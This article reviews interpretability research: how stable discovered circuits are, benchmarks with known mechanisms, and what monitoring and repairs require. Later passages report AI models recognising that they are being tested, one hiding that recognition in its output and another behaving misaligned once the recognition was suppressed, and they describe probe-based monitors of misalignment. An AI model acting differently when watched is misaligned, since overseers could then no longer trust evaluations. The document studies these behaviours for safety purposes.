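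Repeating the search 100 times on examples drawn with replacement from the original dataset produced circuits with an average overlap of 0.561. Two circuits of 20 connections with that overlap would share about 14. With newly generated data the overlap was 0.790, and with paraphrased prompts it was 0.799, though the paraphrase test left out one task.

Some of this variation comes from the model itself. Even when Méloux and colleagues measured effects by exact patching in GPT-2, the standard deviation of a connection's effect across inputs was often about half the average effect. With a gradient approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

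The search settings mattered even more. For a task in which Llama had to name a year later than a given one, two settings produced circuits with 10 and 28 connections that shared only three (an overlap of 0.086). Yet the circuits disagreed with the full model about equally often, on 20% and 19% of inputs. So reproducing the model's behaviour was not enough to identify a unique circuit. The overlap of 0.071 on the task of choosing between two names is less informative, because those circuits disagreed with the model on 69% of inputs and so explained little.

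Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resamples. Their measure counts every connection equally, so it could miss a stable core when the weaker parts around it change. *Certified Circuits* (2026) aims for a stronger result, a guarantee that the circuit stays the same under limited changes to the dataset.

In the invented study, the researchers would resample the 450 exploration questions and choose eight heads each time. Two selections that share seven heads have an overlap of $7/9 \approx 0.78$, and two that share four have an overlap of $4/12 \approx 0.33$. Reporting how often each head appears would reveal a core of, say, three heads chosen in almost every sample.

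### Tests on models with known mechanisms

A stable method could still find the wrong circuit every time. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) provides 86 small transformers with known circuits for checking this. The researchers started mostly from short programs and trained each network so that swapping an activation inside the circuit had the same effect as swapping the corresponding variable in the program. They also trained it so that swapping anything outside the circuit left the output unchanged.

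Gupta and colleagues then compared five search methods on 16 of the networks. The best were ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, and a version of attribution patching that averages gradients over several steps. Ordinary attribution patching did poorly. The training may have contributed, because the networks had unusually small gradients. Each network performs only one simple algorithm, so Gupta and colleagues treat the benchmark as a minimum test. A method that fails on it is unlikely to work on a large model, but passing doesn't show that it will.

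Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, added larger models, fixed comparison prompts and a private test set. They score a circuit $C$ by how much of the full model's behaviour it preserves:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is a difference in logits, $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component replaced. The score is the average distance between $f$ and 1 over many circuit sizes, so 0 is best. For GPT-2 on the name task, random circuits scored 0.75 and exact patching of each connection scored 0.02.

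Exact patching did much worse on a model with a known circuit. Its AUROC for identifying the true connections was 0.28, compared with 0.44 for random circuits and 0.81 for the best gradient method. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples, since exact patching is slow, or that testing connections one at a time may not predict their joint effect. The result shows that exact measurements can lead to the wrong circuit, but it comes from a single small model, so it doesn't show that gradient methods are generally better. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and removing components with unstable effects worked particularly well in a later competition using the benchmark.

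These benchmarks don't include agents that decide when to stop. The researchers in the invented study could make their own test by planting known causes of early stopping in copies of the agent. In some runs, they would lower attention to the requirement in eight randomly chosen heads until early stops increased. In others, they would insert a false note saying that two sources agree. An analyst who didn't know which runs were which should find most of the altered heads in the first group and not blame attention in the second.

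### How much explanation is enough

Monitoring requires only a prediction that holds on new runs. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system whose first layer is probes on a model's activations, followed by a model-based reviewer and an investigative agent.

A monitor's usefulness depends on how common the behaviour is. Suppose an attention monitor catches 80% of early stops and wrongly flags 10% of other runs. If 40% of runs stop early, 84% of its alarms are correct, but if only 2% do, that falls to 14%. For the search agent, a harness that counts independent sources would probably be a better monitor than any measure of attention.

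A repair requires evidence that the change works in ordinary use and doesn't cause other problems. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gives an example from Anthropic, whose existing tests found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, partly because the model recognised that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for that recognition, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They fixed a misleading test without fully explaining how the model recognised it, but the 8% is a fair estimate only if subtracting the vector didn't change other relevant behaviour.

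A scientific claim about why the agent stops needs more, including stable components, causal tests in both directions, and a description of what information passes between the components. Researchers disagree about how much effort this deserves. Lindsey (December 2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-term goal of fully explaining neural networks and now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

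One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so their text reveals less. Another is the need to investigate incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real targets. Lindsey says such investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" or which parts of the context drove its decision, much like the question about the search agent.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the team's newer tools, which translates activations into text. The researchers trained one model to describe an activation and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model internally represented that it was being tested but did not mention this in its output, and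 the researchers checked these findings with other methods. Such checks matter because training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward truthful descriptions. For the search agent, a description such as "already has two sources" would justify testing the miscounting explanation but would not prove it.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal essay by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, defends the goal of full understanding. It argues mainly that people who don't know why a fix works can't tell when it will stop working. The essay compares partial methods to finding a software bug by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a proper debugger. It concedes that every current method scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding. One reply objects that no one could hold every detail of a large model in mind, and that components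 that compensate for one another make even approximate answers unreliable.

Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* gives a more recent reason for optimism. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (apparently a neuron's positive and negative activations counted separately) have one main job, though the share depends on how broadly one defines a job. A companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, also finds that neurons activate sparsely and that short descriptions can capture what they do.

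These results concern neurons in feed-forward layers. They could help researchers trace how the search agent turns an unmet requirement into a decision to continue, but they would not show which attention heads carry information about that requirement. An engineer who only wants two sources per answer can have the harness reject answers with fewer. Understanding the mechanism is more useful when no program can check the requirement, such as "keep searching until the evidence is convincing", because the engineer then needs to know whether the agent overlooked the instruction or misjudged the evidence.
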